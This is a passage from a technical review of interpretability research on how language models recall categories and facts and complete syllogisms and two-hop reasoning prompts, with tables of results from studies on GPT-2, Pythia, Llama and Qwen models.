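More recently, Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) studied five open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters in *The Intrusion Pathway*. They found that MLP outputs at the subject token favoured that subject's attributes over another subject's. Cancelling those outputs lowered the correct answer's logit. But cancelling them removes everything the MLPs write at that token, so the loss of the attributes may not account for the whole drop.

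### Subject heads and relation heads

In 2023 Mor Geva and colleagues proposed that information about the relation moves to the prompt's last position, where attention heads extract the matching fact from the subject's enriched representation. In *Summing Up The Facts* (2023), Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda found a less selective process. They mainly studied Pythia-2.8b, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, on prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of".

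Their main tool was direct logit attribution. The residual stream is a sum, and the final conversion to logits is close to linear, so the researchers could calculate how much each head directly adds to the logit of each possible answer. They also split each head's contribution according to the tokens it attended to. They found four kinds of contribution at the last position:

- Subject heads attend to the subject and raise the logits of its attributes, whatever the prompt asks. When a prompt asks for Michael Jordan's country, one of them still promotes "basketball".
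- Relation heads attend to the relation words and promote many answers of the right type. For "is in the country of", they promote a range of countries, and the subject makes little difference.
- Mixed heads attend to both and tend to favour the correct answer.
- MLPs at the last position also promote many answers of the right type, without favouring the correct one.

The correct answer wins because it gets support from both the subject and the relation. If is-a recall works this way, the contributions for "A sparrow is a kind of" might look like this (the numbers are invented, and mixed heads are left out):

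| Possible answer | Subject heads | Relation heads | MLPs | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| bird | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| feathers | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| fish | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The model's real rankings show traces of such a sum. After "Tom Brady plays the sport of", Pythia ranked "football" first, but its top five also included two other sports, "golf" and "baseball", and another fact about Brady, "quarterback".

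The boundaries between the types of head are somewhat arbitrary, as the researchers acknowledge. They counted a head as a subject head for a relation if the subject tokens contributed more than ten times as much as the relation tokens, and as a relation head if the reverse was true. Direct logit attribution also misses any effect a head has through later parts of the model. In a causal test, patching the most important relation heads did not lower performance on average, which suggests that their output depends little on the subject. Preliminary results suggest that it depends more on the subject in larger models.

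Some relation heads serve more than one relation. L13H31, for example, is important for both sports and countries. A head that promotes category words whenever a prompt contains "is a kind of" would be an obvious candidate for a reusable is-a component. But Chughtai and colleagues did not look for one. Their 106 prompts covered ten relations:

- a person's university, sport, league and country of origin
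- a landmark's city, country and continent
- a country's capital
- the company behind a product
- a food's main macronutrient

They found the same three types of head in GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9b, using the sport and country relations.

They also avoided prompts with several correct answers, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", which could continue with "Paris" or "France". Most category prompts have this problem. For example, a sparrow is a songbird, a bird and an animal.

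The additive account also explains why swapping "sparrow" for "salmon" hides the parts of the model that respond to the request for a category. Relation heads raise the logits of "bird" and "fish" by similar amounts in both prompts, so their effects cancel out in the logit difference. Chughtai and colleagues similarly criticize the indirect-object circuit for explaining how the model chooses between two names but not why it gives a name at all.

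### A circuit for naming hypernyms

In 2024, Hanna and colleagues compared circuit-finding methods in GPT-2 small on six tasks, including category recall. Given "diamonds, and other", the model should continue with "gems" or "gemstones". The wording follows work by Marti Hearst, who in 1992 used such phrases to collect hypernyms automatically from text. A hypernym naturally follows such a phrase, so even a weak model will often produce one. The corrupted prompts named something from another category, such as cars, which are vehicles.

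A simple logit difference doesn't work when there is more than one correct answer, so the researchers added up the probabilities of the correct hypernyms and subtracted those of the incorrect ones. They kept only the 198 prompts on which GPT-2 small scored at least 0.1. Its average on these was still only 0.21, compared with 0.81 on a task that required naming a year later than a given one, so the circuit describes a model that can barely do the task.

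The hypernym circuit is also large. The researchers aimed for 1–2% of the model's connections and at least 85% of its performance, but full performance on hypernyms took about 2,000 connections, or 6%. They used circuits of 200 to 300 connections for naming a country's capital and for two variants of the later-year task. The successful hypernym circuit came from a version of EAP-IG, the gradient method described earlier. Plain attribution patching recovered only about half the performance at the same size, and circuits based on exact patching also fell short. The researchers caution that the successful circuit may omit important heads that work against the correct answer. Hypernym circuits were especially hard to find in GPT-2 XL and Pythia-2.8B too.

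The circuit may be large because GPT-2 small has learned its categories so poorly that many weak contributions have to add up. Or gems, vehicles and other categories may each depend on partly different connections, and a circuit for all 198 prompts would have to include them all. This second explanation would count against a single is-a mechanism, but testing it would require finding a separate circuit for each category.

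The researchers also ran each task's circuit on the other tasks. The closest match for hypernyms was a task with prompts such as "Tirana, the capital of", where the answer is "Albania". The two circuits shared 58% of the heads and MLPs found in either one, but far fewer connections. On the capital prompts, the hypernym circuit scored 0.61 for faithfulness, where 1 would match the capital circuit itself. The capital circuit scored only 0.2 on hypernyms.

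Hanna and colleagues suggest that the two circuits overlap because both tasks involve retrieving a property of a given word. That is plausible, but the score of 0.61 is weak evidence for it, because the hypernym circuit is so large that it also did moderately well on subject-verb agreement and on choosing "he" or "she" for a profession. The score of 0.2 is more informative, because it shows that the parts sufficient for recalling a capital's country are far from sufficient for recalling a hypernym.

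The capital circuit did work well on prompts that asked for the capital of a country, and vice versa. This is surprising, because models trained on "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A". Chughtai and colleagues argue that this failure happens because recall runs only from the subject to its attribute. The two findings are compatible if a model stores each direction separately but retrieves both with many of the same parts. Likewise, parts that take "sparrow" to "bird" might also help the model name an example of a bird, even if the model has no single two-way link between "sparrow" and "bird".

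### Decoding a category with a linear map

Whichever heads are involved, the overall step from an enriched subject to an answer may be fairly simple. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, proposed that for some relations it is approximately

o ≈ Ws + b,

where s is the vector at the subject's last token in an early or middle layer, and o is the final-layer vector from which the model reads the answer. W is a matrix and b a vector, and both stay the same for every subject of the relation. If the formula holds for superclasses, one W and one b take "sparrow" to "bird" and "hammer" to "tool".

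The researchers got W from the model's Jacobian, a matrix of rates of change that records how much each number in o changes when each number in s changes slightly. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model on eight facts that share a relation, such as sparrow and bird.
2. For each fact, compute the Jacobian J and the remainder o − Js.
3. Average the eight Jacobians to get W, and the eight remainders to get b.
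4. Multiply W by a constant (2.25 for GPT-J, a model with about 6 billion parameters), because the average Jacobian underestimates how much o changes from one subject to another.

To see the idea with single numbers, suppose s is 2, o is 7 and the rate of change is 3. Then b is 7 − 3 × 2 = 1, and the formula predicts 3 × 4 + 1 = 13 for a new subject with s = 4. (This leaves out the constant in step 4.)

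They tested each map in two ways. Faithfulness is the share of new subjects for which the map and the full model give the same answer. Causality tests whether running the map backwards can change the model's answer. To turn a sparrow into a fish, the researchers would take o′ from a prompt about a fish and compute

Δs = W†(o′ − o),

where W† is an approximate inverse of W. They would then add Δs to the sparrow's vector and check whether the model's top answer became "fish".

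They tested 47 relations, using only facts the model already got right. These are some of the results for GPT-J:

| Relation | Possible answers | Faithfulness | Causality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Object to superclass | 10 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| Country to capital | 24 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Person to occupation | 31 | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| Company to chief executive | 287 | 0.06 | 0.31 |

The superclass relation corresponds most closely to subclass-of. GPT-J got about 53 of the data set's 76 examples right. There are only ten possible answers, so guessing is easier than it is for chief executives, but 0.85 is still far above chance.

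The superclass result supports reuse across concepts, the weakest kind of reuse. A map estimated from eight objects worked for most of the others. Eight examples can't cover ten classes, so the map probably also worked for objects in classes it had no examples of. The causality score shows that changing the vector in the predicted way usually changes the answer. But the score measures only the answer to the edited relation, so it doesn't show whether an edited sparrow keeps its other properties.

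Occupation is the closest relation to instance-of, since "Angela Merkel is a politician" puts a person in a class. It had three times as many possible answers, and the relations that fitted worst tended to have very large answer sets, so its lower scores don't show that models handle instance-of differently. The experiments used a separate W and b for each relation and did not test whether the superclass map works for occupations.

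The maps also give some evidence about enrichment. They worked less well when the researchers applied them to the subject's initial vector, before any layer had processed it. For the relation between athletes and sports, the map worked from layer 7 to 17, then faithfulness dropped sharply. When the prompts had no relation words, so that the sport came immediately after the name, faithfulness kept improving in later layers. The researchers suggest that later layers at the subject's position stop adding facts about the subject and prepare to predict the next word.

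In 2023, models seemed to encode some relations linearly and others, such as company to chief executive, in a more complicated way. Later work with more data makes it harder to interpret the cases where a linear account fails. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, assembled 4,610 people, companies, films, buildings and programming languages, with 42 relations between them and their attributes. At each layer of five models, the largest with 14 billion parameters, they trained linear probes to predict the output vector for the answer's first token from the subject's vector. They tested each probe on subjects it had not been trained on.

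Linear probes recovered information about attributes in all five models. At the best layer, the probes ranked the correct answer first, out of the model's whole vocabulary, for 58–66% of facts about people and 33–46% of facts about films. On facts from T-REx, a data set that matches Wikipedia text with Wikidata entries, they did so for 53–55%, compared with 14–18% for always guessing the most common answer.

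Some of the relations, such as a building's type or a film's genre, resemble instance-of, but none was subclass-of. On the T-REx facts, probes in two Llama models were right about 42% of the time for genre and about 85% of the time for the languages a person speaks.

Some of the 2023 failures may therefore be due to the small number of examples rather than to how the model stores the facts. But the two methods measure different things. Hernandez and colleagues derived their maps from the model's own computation and tested them by intervention, while Ravfogel and colleagues used trained probes and acknowledge that their evidence from these five models is correlational.

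Their causal evidence comes from one-layer transformers trained on random facts about 4,096 subjects. After training, they froze the MLP, invented new facts and reset the subjects' vectors to encode the new answers. The MLP then selected many of the correct answers without retraining, so it had learned a general way to select the requested attribute. When the vectors were too small to hold all the facts, most errors were other facts about the right subject, as if a model completed "A sparrow is a kind of" with "feathers". If large models contain a selector like this, it could retrieve both categories and other attributes, depending on the relation words.

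### Neurons that respond to a relation

In *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) searched the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 for individual MLP neurons that respond to a relation whatever the subject. For each relation, they compared prompts that used it with four times as many prompts that used other relations. They averaged each neuron's output over all the tokens in a prompt, then scored how well that average distinguished the two groups. They took the 3,000 highest-scoring neurons, about 0.4% of the MLP neurons in the smaller model, as the relation's neurons. Most were in the middle layers.

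The researchers then set these neurons to zero and tested the model on 50 new facts per relation, about subjects they hadn't used to select the neurons. Accuracy fell for most relations, while setting 3,000 random neurons to zero made little difference. The selected neurons therefore affect more than the facts used to find them. They may partly be responding to wording, because the new prompts used the same templates. But setting them to zero also lowered accuracy on most relations when the researchers translated the prompts into other languages, so wording alone can't explain the result.

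Some relations depended on far fewer neurons than others. Removing 50 neurons cut the model's accuracy at naming a star's constellation from 80% to 50%, but removing 50,000 still left it about 20% accurate at naming a person's occupation. Liu and colleagues suggest that relations with fewer possible answers depend on fewer neurons. That can't be the whole explanation, because the data set they used has 31 possible answers for each of these two relations.

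Removing one relation's neurons often affected others:

- Removing the neurons for a person's sport greatly lowered accuracy on playing positions, but the reverse was not true.
- Removing the neurons for fathers lowered accuracy on mothers. In the smaller model, the two sets had 2,053 of their 3,000 neurons in common.
- Removing the neurons for constellations lowered accuracy on the continents of landmarks, perhaps because both relations involve location.
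- In the smaller model, accuracy on mothers rose when the researchers removed the neurons for any of five other relations.

Many of these effects differed between the two models, and relations that shared many neurons did not always affect each other strongly. The study therefore doesn't support a simple division of neurons into relation-specific and general ones.

The study's 12 relations did not include superclass, because the researchers required more than 300 facts per relation and superclass has only 76 in the data set they used, which came from Hernandez and colleagues. They also looked for neurons that respond to a subject's class, such as company or landmark, using prompts such as "Lincoln has a". Some of these were also neurons for relations that involve the class, but most class neurons were not relation neurons. This suggests that the model represents a subject's class largely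 separately from the relation in the prompt. However, the comparison only counted shared neurons and did not test whether the class neurons help the model name a category.

### How much of this applies to is-a

The direct evidence on category recall is the 198 hypernym prompts and the 76 superclass examples. Both sets cover familiar things and broad classes, and neither compares subclass-of with instance-of. The other findings come from facts about people, places, companies and products.

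Enrichment is the safest part to apply to categories, because the model processes "sparrow" before it receives the question. How much recalling a category depends on enrichment is less certain. Chughtai and colleagues avoided attributes such as gender because a name like "Michael" probably indicates "male" without any enrichment. "Sparrow" might indicate "bird" in the same way, though the results from linear maps hint that it doesn't do so fully. Edits to the gender of a name worked best on the initial vector, while edits to an object's superclass worked best at layer 7 of GPT-J. These results don't show how much worse the superclass edits would have been on the initial vector.

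The additive account explains why a model asked for the category of a sparrow outputs "bird" rather than "feathers", which is not a category, or "fish", which is the wrong one. But "songbird" and "animal" are also correct categories, so subject heads and relation heads could both promote all three words. The account does not yet explain why the model outputs "bird" instead of the other two.

These studies also don't show whether any relation heads respond to requests for a category across subject areas. To test this, researchers could check whether the same heads promote "bird" for a sparrow, "tool" for a hammer and "politician" for Angela Merkel.

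## How does a model chain "All A are B" and "All B are C"?

In the prompt "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are", the correct completion, C, follows from combining two subclass-of statements. Because the terms are only letters, a model can't recall the answer. Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2025), in *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, traced how GPT-2 medium, a 2019 model with 345 million parameters, completes such prompts. The circuit they found works mainly by lowering the score of B, the term that links the two premises. But B appears twice in the premises and C only once, so a model could pass the test by avoiding repeated terms, without using the subclass relation.

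### The completion task

Barbara is the logicians' name for the syllogism that goes from "All A are B" and "All B are C" to "All A are C". An answer counts as correct if the model gives C a higher probability than B, so guessing would score 50%. GPT-2 medium scored 67%. The researchers chose it over GPT-2 small because its average accuracy across their three sets of prompts was more than five times as high.

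B is also a valid answer, because "all A are B" restates the first premise and so follows from the premises just as "all A are C" does. The task therefore measures whether the model prefers the new conclusion to the restated premise.

Each of the three sets had 90 prompts:

- **Letters.** The researchers drew random triples of letters and used each triple in six arrangements, which should largely cancel out any preference for particular letters.
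- **True premises,** such as "All men are humans. All humans are mortal."
- **False premises,** such as "All pilots are people. All people are blond."

For the last two sets, the researchers chained statements from GenericsKB, a collection of everyday generalisations. Adding "all" can make a generalisation false, as it does with "people are blond". GPT-4 sorted the results into true and false, and the researchers checked them by hand.

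They then corrupted the prompts in two ways:

| Prompt | Wording |
| --- | --- |
| Clean | All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are |
| Middle term changed | All A are B. All D are C. Therefore, all A are |
| All terms changed | All D are E. All E are F. Therefore, all D are |

In each case they used activation patching and measured the logit difference, here the score for C minus the score for B. Changing the middle term breaks the link between the premises, so C no longer follows. Parts of the model that restore the preference for C when patched must respond to something about the second B. Changing all the letters keeps the structure of the argument, so patching then shows which parts carry B or C to the answer.

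### Four phases in GPT-2 medium

Kim and colleagues write head 10 in layer 11 as 11.10. They divide the computation into four phases:

1. **Repeating the first premise.** At the final "are", heads 9.9, 11.1 and 12.1 attend strongly to the first B and copy it. The prompt has already contained "A are B", so B is a natural continuation the second time "A are" appears. This is like the "Mr D" example of induction described earlier, except that the heads match two tokens instead of one.
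2. **Detecting the repeated term.** At the second B, heads 5.8, 6.1, 6.15 and 7.2 attend to the full stop after the first B. That position probably holds the information that the token before it was B.
3. **Suppressing B.** At the position of C, head 11.10 attends to the second B more than to any other token, and writes information that lowers B's score.
4. **Moving C to the end.** At the final position, heads 14.14, 15.14 and 18.12 attend to C and copy it. Head 19.1 attends to A and the second B, and works against B.

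(One sentence in the paper's main text gives 11.11 instead of 11.1, but its appendix has 11.1.)

Several methods provide evidence for suppression. Heads 11.10 and 19.1 stood out when the researchers changed the middle term, and path patching showed that 11.10 depends on the four heads in phase 2. The researchers also used the model's weights to calculate what 11.10 would write if it attended to each letter of the alphabet. Attending to a letter generally lowered that letter's score, which suggests that the head suppresses whatever letter it attends to, although the calculation leaves out the rescaling of vectors between steps.

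It is less certain how the suppression signal reaches the final token, where the model makes its prediction. Head 11.10 writes the signal at C's position, six tokens earlier. The researchers' account requires another head to carry it to the end, but they don't report this as a result.

To find the heads in phase 4 and their opponents, the researchers patched each head's value vectors, which hold the information it moves. They kept the nine heads with unusually large effects, then compared the effects at different positions:

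|effect at C| − |effect at first B + effect at second B|

Suppose a head's effect is 0.6 at C and −0.1 at each B. The result is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4, so the head mostly handles C. If patching the head also raises the overall logit difference, the researchers classify it as copying C. If patching a head raises the logit difference but the head mostly handles B, they classify it as suppressing B.

Four of the nine heads pushed towards C, and the other five (9.9, 11.1, 12.1, 17.2 and 23.10) pushed towards B. Kim and colleagues therefore describe the circuit as error correction, in which the model first tends to repeat B and later heads reverse this. They note that a human expert would instead apply a rule of inference.

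### Testing the circuit on letters

The researchers next used mean ablation to test whether the circuit is necessary and sufficient. Replacing the circuit's heads with their averages, one after another, steadily lowered the logit difference. When they instead averaged every head and then restored only the circuit's heads, performance fully recovered. By this test the circuit is both necessary and sufficient, though the MLPs were left intact throughout. The result also held with numbers instead of letters, and with "Each … is" instead of "All … are".

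Mean ablation can make a circuit look better than it is. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, showed this with the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small. That circuit supposedly finds the name that appears twice and outputs the other one. The researchers added sentences that repeated the correct name as well:

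| Mentions of the correct name | Full model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3.48 | 3.12 |
| 2 | 2.12 | 2.72 |
| 3 | 1.23 | 3.17 |

The full model did worse with each repetition, but the isolated circuit's performance barely dropped. The ablation had left the heads that detect repetition connected to only one name, the second mention of the wrong one. The circuit could therefore suppress only the wrong name, so it kept getting the right answer for a reason that doesn't apply in the full model.

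Something similar could affect the syllogism result. Every Barbara prompt has 15 tokens, and C is always the ninth. If the researchers averaged head outputs separately at each position, those averages could still contain information about where the answer usually is. Testing prompts with the premises in the opposite order would help rule this out.

### When the premises contradict common belief

The circuit found on letters was still necessary when the premises used real words. When the premises were true, restoring the circuit recovered much of the model's performance. When they were false, restoring more of its heads improved performance but never returned it to the original level, so the circuit was not sufficient.

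Kim and colleagues conclude that beliefs encoded in other heads contaminate the circuit. But removing those heads made the model worse at completing "all pilots are" with the false conclusion "blond". If the heads only made false conclusions less likely, removing them should have had the opposite effect. Some heads outside the circuit must therefore contribute to the false conclusion, perhaps through an association between "people" and "blond".

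A second test gives clearer evidence that the words matter. In a Barbara syllogism, the choice between B and C shouldn't depend on what A is. The researchers changed A and measured the drop in the logit difference:

| Terms | Average drop | Change from baseline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Letters | 0.00 (± 0.64) | 0.35% |
| Real words | 0.66 (± 1.27) | 299.96% |

The last figure implies the original logit difference for real words was only about 0.22. So, on average, changing the subject made the model prefer B. The wide spread suggests the effect varied a lot between prompts.

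The researchers attribute the drop to knowledge carried by additional attention heads. MLPs could also contribute by adding facts at "men" that directly support "mortal" without using the premises. Changing the subject would remove that support, but it could also make a true first premise absurd. The experiment doesn't separate these effects.

Other research also finds that beliefs interfere with logic. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) reports that most of the models it tested did better when the logically correct answer was also the intuitive one. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) partly explains this. It finds that the directions representing "valid" and "plausible" in the residual stream are similar, and that intervening on one affects the model's judgement of the other. The paper suggests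 the directions are similar because most valid arguments in training texts also have true premises. These results concern models judging arguments and don't show which heads cause the bias when a model completes one.

### Fifteen forms of syllogism

Kim and colleagues also tested their circuit on all 15 forms of syllogism that are valid even if a class is empty. C is the correct completion in every case.

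| Form | Prompt | Accuracy | Necessary | Sufficient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Datisi | Some B are A. All B are C. Therefore, some A are | 84% | Yes | Yes |
| Disamis | All B are A. Some B are C. Therefore, some A are | 68% | Yes | Yes |
| Dimaris | All B are A. Some C are B. Therefore, some A are | 68% | Yes | Yes |
| Barbara | All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are | 67% | Yes | Yes |
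| Celarent | All A are B. No B are C. Therefore, no A are | 59% | Yes | No |
| Fresison | Some B are A. No C are B. Therefore, some A are not | 53% | Yes | No |
| Ferison | Some B are A. No B are C. Therefore, some A are not | 53% | Yes | No |
| Darii | Some A are B. All B are C. Therefore, some A are | 43% | Yes | Yes |
| Baroco | Some A are not B. All C are B. Therefore, some A are not | 24% | No | No |
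| Camenes | No B are A. All C are B. Therefore, no A are | 24% | No | No |
| Bocardo | All B are A. Some B are not C. Therefore, some A are not | 22% | Yes | No |
| Ferio | Some A are B. No B are C. Therefore, some A are not | 18% | Yes | No |
| Festino | Some A are B. No C are B. Therefore, some A are not | 9% | No | No |
| Cesare | All A are B. No C are B. Therefore, no A are | 8% | No | No |
| Camestres | No A are B. All C are B. Therefore, no A are | 4% | No | No |

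The circuit was necessary and sufficient for all four forms on which the model's accuracy was at least 60%. The researchers take this as evidence that its parts matter for syllogisms in general. But the circuit also met both conditions for Darii, where the model usually preferred B, so a circuit can pass the ablation tests even if the model doesn't get the inference right.

GPT-2 medium's 4% accuracy on Camestres means it preferred B in nearly every prompt, so it wasn't guessing. In all 15 forms, B appears twice in the premises and C once. A model that reliably suppressed repeated terms or reliably followed the logic would get every form right, so GPT-2 medium does neither reliably.

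Negation and copying seem to explain much of the pattern. Accuracy averaged 66% on the five forms without "no" or "not". On the negative forms, it averaged 11% when both premises ended in B and 38% otherwise. When both premises end in B, the model has two examples of B to copy at the end of the next sentence. This evidence is only suggestive because there are so few forms, but it fits the finding that the model starts by repeating what it has read.

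In Dimaris, the second premise is "Some C are B", so C comes before the second B. Because attention heads can't attend to later tokens, head 11.10 can't attend from C to the second B as it does in Barbara. The circuit is still necessary and sufficient for Dimaris, so the same heads must contribute in some other way. Their importance for both forms therefore doesn't show that the model carries out the same four phases in both.

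### Other models

The researchers repeated the analysis on other sizes of GPT-2 and on three other families of open models, all with about 1.5 billion parameters or fewer. GPT-2 large and XL showed similar suppression, but their heads contributed in more complicated ways. XL was less accurate than large on letters but more accurate on real words, so the researchers suggested that world knowledge plays a bigger part in larger models.

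These are the accuracies for the other families on Barbara:

| Model | Letters | True premises | False premises | Suppression of B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia-70M | 19% | 2% | 2% | Erratic |
| Pythia-160M | 0% | 12% | 21% | Erratic |
| Pythia-410M | 99% | 40% | 51% | Like GPT-2 medium |
| Pythia-1B | 30% | 31% | 43% | Like GPT-2 medium |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 100% | 81% | 70% | Like GPT-2 medium |
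| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100% | 96% | 90% | At the last token |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100% | 99% | 90% | At the last token |

The suppressing head has a similar function in the Qwen models, but it acts at the last token, where the model makes its prediction, instead of at C. A version of GPT-2 medium fine-tuned on argumentative texts behaved almost exactly like the original, so the circuit probably came from the original training.

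This comparison is weaker evidence than the main experiment because the researchers chose each model's suppression head by hand, partly from its patching score, and compared activity patterns without repeating the ablation tests. Pythia-1B had a similar pattern but usually scored B above C, so the pattern alone isn't enough for a correct answer.

The truth of the premises doesn't affect all the models in the same way either. Llama and Qwen did better with true premises, but three of the four Pythia models did better with false ones. The true and false sets also used different words, with 70 different middle terms in the true set and 35 in the false set, so truth may not be the only reason for the differences.

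Qwen's high scores don't necessarily mean that it is good at syllogisms. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), which describes an entry in a competition on separating logical form from content, found that the newer and larger Qwen 3 4B had limited ability at syllogistic reasoning and was strongly affected by content. The two tests differ in several ways, and choosing C over B in a fixed template may be much easier than the competition task.

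### Class inclusion or repeated terms?

The main experiment can't distinguish suppression of repeated terms from reasoning about classes. Changing the second B to D breaks the logical link but also removes the repetition, so heads that respond to either change would stand out. Replacing letters with numbers, or "all" with "each", doesn't separate the two effects, because the middle term is still repeated.

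The behaviour of the individual heads in other tasks favours the simpler explanation. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) describes an indirect-object circuit that detects the repeated name, suppresses attention to it and outputs the remaining name. The Barbara syllogism has the same pattern, with B as the repeated term and C as the remaining one.

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* covers the same model, GPT-2 medium, and finds many of the same heads in tasks that don't involve classes:

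- Head 19.1 lowers the score of the repeated name in the indirect-object task, and is the most important head for that task.
- Heads 14.14 and 15.14 copy the answer in that task and when the model names an object's colour.
- Heads 5.8, 6.1, 6.15, 7.2, 9.9 and 11.1 help the model name a year later than a given one. Several of them find an earlier match in the text, which is also their role in the syllogism circuit.

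That accounts for nine of the 14 heads in the four phases and the list of movers. The paper does not name 11.10, the main suppression head, in any of its circuits. This head could be specific to syllogisms, but it tends to lower the score of any letter it attends to, which suggests a more general role.

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) found in *Copy Suppression* that head 10.7 in GPT-2 small lowers a token's score when earlier parts of the model predict it and it has already appeared in the text. The head does this across all kinds of text, and this function explains 76.9% of its effect. In the syllogism task, the early heads predict B and B has already appeared, so a head of this kind would suppress B even if it had appeared only once. This resembles Qwen's suppression at the last token more closely than it resembles 11.10, which acts earlier.

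These results don't rule out that the model uses class inclusion. General-purpose heads could carry out steps in a real inference, with another part of the model controlling when they are used. But the results can be explained without such a process. Kim and colleagues conclude that the model has learned a transferable mechanism but not abstract logical rules.

### Prompts that would separate the explanations

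New prompts could separate the link between the premises from the repetition of B. Here are five possibilities, with the answers that each explanation predicts:

| Prompt | Following class inclusion | Avoiding repeated terms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All A are B. All B are C. All D are E. All E are F. Therefore, all A are | C, not F | C or F |
| All A are B. All B are C. All D are C. Therefore, all A are | C or B, not D | D |
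| All A are B. All C are B. Therefore, all A are | B, not C | C |
| All A admire B. All B admire C. Therefore, all A admire | B, not C | C |
| All poets are humans. All people are mortal. Therefore, all poets are | mortal or humans | No preference among humans, people and mortal |

The first prompt is the most useful because C and F each appear once, so a model that only avoids repeated terms would not favor either one. If the model answers C, and switches to F when the last sentence begins "Therefore, all D", it must be using the links between the terms.

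The second prompt repeats both the correct answer and its rival, following Nainani and colleagues. The fourth keeps the repeated words but uses a relation that is not transitive. The fifth links the premises validly through two synonyms, without repeating any class name in them.

In the third prompt, the model could get the correct answer, B, by copying the end of either premise, so researchers should also measure whether the suppression heads still lower B's score. If the heads lower it just as strongly when C doesn't follow, they are responding to repetition, and the model must be getting its answer some other way.

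Research suggests that larger models can do more than suppress repeated terms. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) covers five models, including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-30B-A3B. Heads that match a rule's conditions are concentrated in the middle layers, and a few heads have most of the effect on which rule the model selects. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) also finds specialised heads in Qwen3, Llama-3.1 and Mistral models on chains of one or two rules, but it analyses only prompts the models answered correctly. Both papers study rules in general, so they don't show whether the same heads would follow a chain of classes.

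## How does a model apply a class rule to a named individual among distracting premises?

In "Socrates is human. All humans are mortal. Therefore, Socrates is", a model can again find the answer by avoiding the repeated term. Adding "Rex is a dog. All dogs are furry" removes this shortcut, because "furry" isn't repeated either. To choose "mortal" reliably, the model has to use the link between Socrates and humans.

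### Pretrained models often guess

Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?*, mixed irrelevant chains into two-step arguments. None of their six templates states a rule about all humans, although the paper opens with Socrates. In the closest template to such a rule, the model is given the premises that Amy lives in Zorvath and that people in Zorvath speak Thai, and must complete "Amy speaks". Another template goes from a species to its genus and family. The rest concern grandparents, locations and time zones.

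One distracting chain cut Llama-2-7B's probability for the correct answer by about half on every type of template, so the problem is not specific to classes. With more chains, the model gave the correct answer about the same probability as each wrong one.

Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo-7B behaved similarly with one distracting chain. With more chains, Llama and Qwen favoured the correct ending, but OLMo did not. All four models are base models that had to answer immediately, so the results may not apply to larger models or to models that write out their reasoning.

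### What a three-layer transformer learns

To study the guessing, the researchers trained a transformer with three layers and one attention head per layer. Each prompt mixed five two-step chains, written as pairs of arbitrary tokens, and ended with the first token of one chain. The model had to output that chain's last token. The tokens changed roles from prompt to prompt, so memorising pairs did not help.

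For about 400 training steps, the model learned to spread its probability evenly over the five endings. After about 800 steps, its accuracy jumped to nearly 100%. Skipping the MLPs made almost no difference, so the attention heads performed the computation.

Here is a shortened prompt with two chains, using real words:

Socrates human / Rex dog / dog furry / human mortal / Socrates

In layer 1, the second word of each pair attends to the first and stores a copy of it. During the guessing phase, each of these words then collects the first words of all the pairs so far:

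| Word | Stored in layer 1 | Collected in layer 2 while guessing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| human | Socrates | Socrates |
| dog | Rex | Socrates, Rex |
| furry | dog | Socrates, Rex, dog |
| mortal | human | Socrates, Rex, dog, human |

In layer 3, the final "Socrates" attends equally to all four words in the first column. Each word raises its own score and lowers the scores of the words it has collected. "Human" and "dog" therefore cancel out, leaving "furry" and "mortal" tied. Without the Rex chain, only "mortal" would be left, so the same guessing procedure would give the right answer. This cancellation is similar to the suppression of the middle term in GPT-2 medium.

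After the jump, the model handles the prompt differently:

1. In layer 1, "human" still stores "Socrates", and "mortal" still stores "human".
2. In layer 2, the final "Socrates" attends to the word that has stored "Socrates". That word is "human", and the head copies it to the final position.
3. In layer 3, the final position uses "human" to find the word that has stored "human". That word is "mortal", which becomes the answer.

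"Furry" has stored "dog", so it matches neither search. The procedure works with any number of distracting chains, but it needs one more layer for each extra step in the chain.

The evidence for these steps comes mainly from attention patterns and converting internal vectors into word scores, not from patching individual heads. The account of the guessing phase is also slightly inconsistent. In the main text, layer 1 copies the previous word in both phases, but in the appendix, its attention at step 400 is spread over all earlier tokens.

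To explain the jump, Guo and colleagues built a simulation with just three parameters, α, β and γ, one for each step. The weight on the right token at each step is

w₁ = S(α, N), w₂ = S(βw₁, 2N), w₃ = S(γw₁w₂, 2N),

where S(u, M) = eᵘ / (eᵘ + M), and N reflects the length of the prompt. Each step depends on the ones before it. If w₁ is 0.04, raising β from 0 to 5 multiplies eᵘ in the second step by only about 1.2. If w₁ is 0.9, the same increase multiplies it by about 90. In the simulation, the error stayed flat for about 1,000 steps and then fell suddenly as all three parameters rose together. The simulation left out guessing, and the slow early improvement disappeared, which supports the idea that guessing produced that improvement.

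The trained model only follows links, so given "Socrates human" and "human species", it would output "species".

### What the check on Llama confirmed

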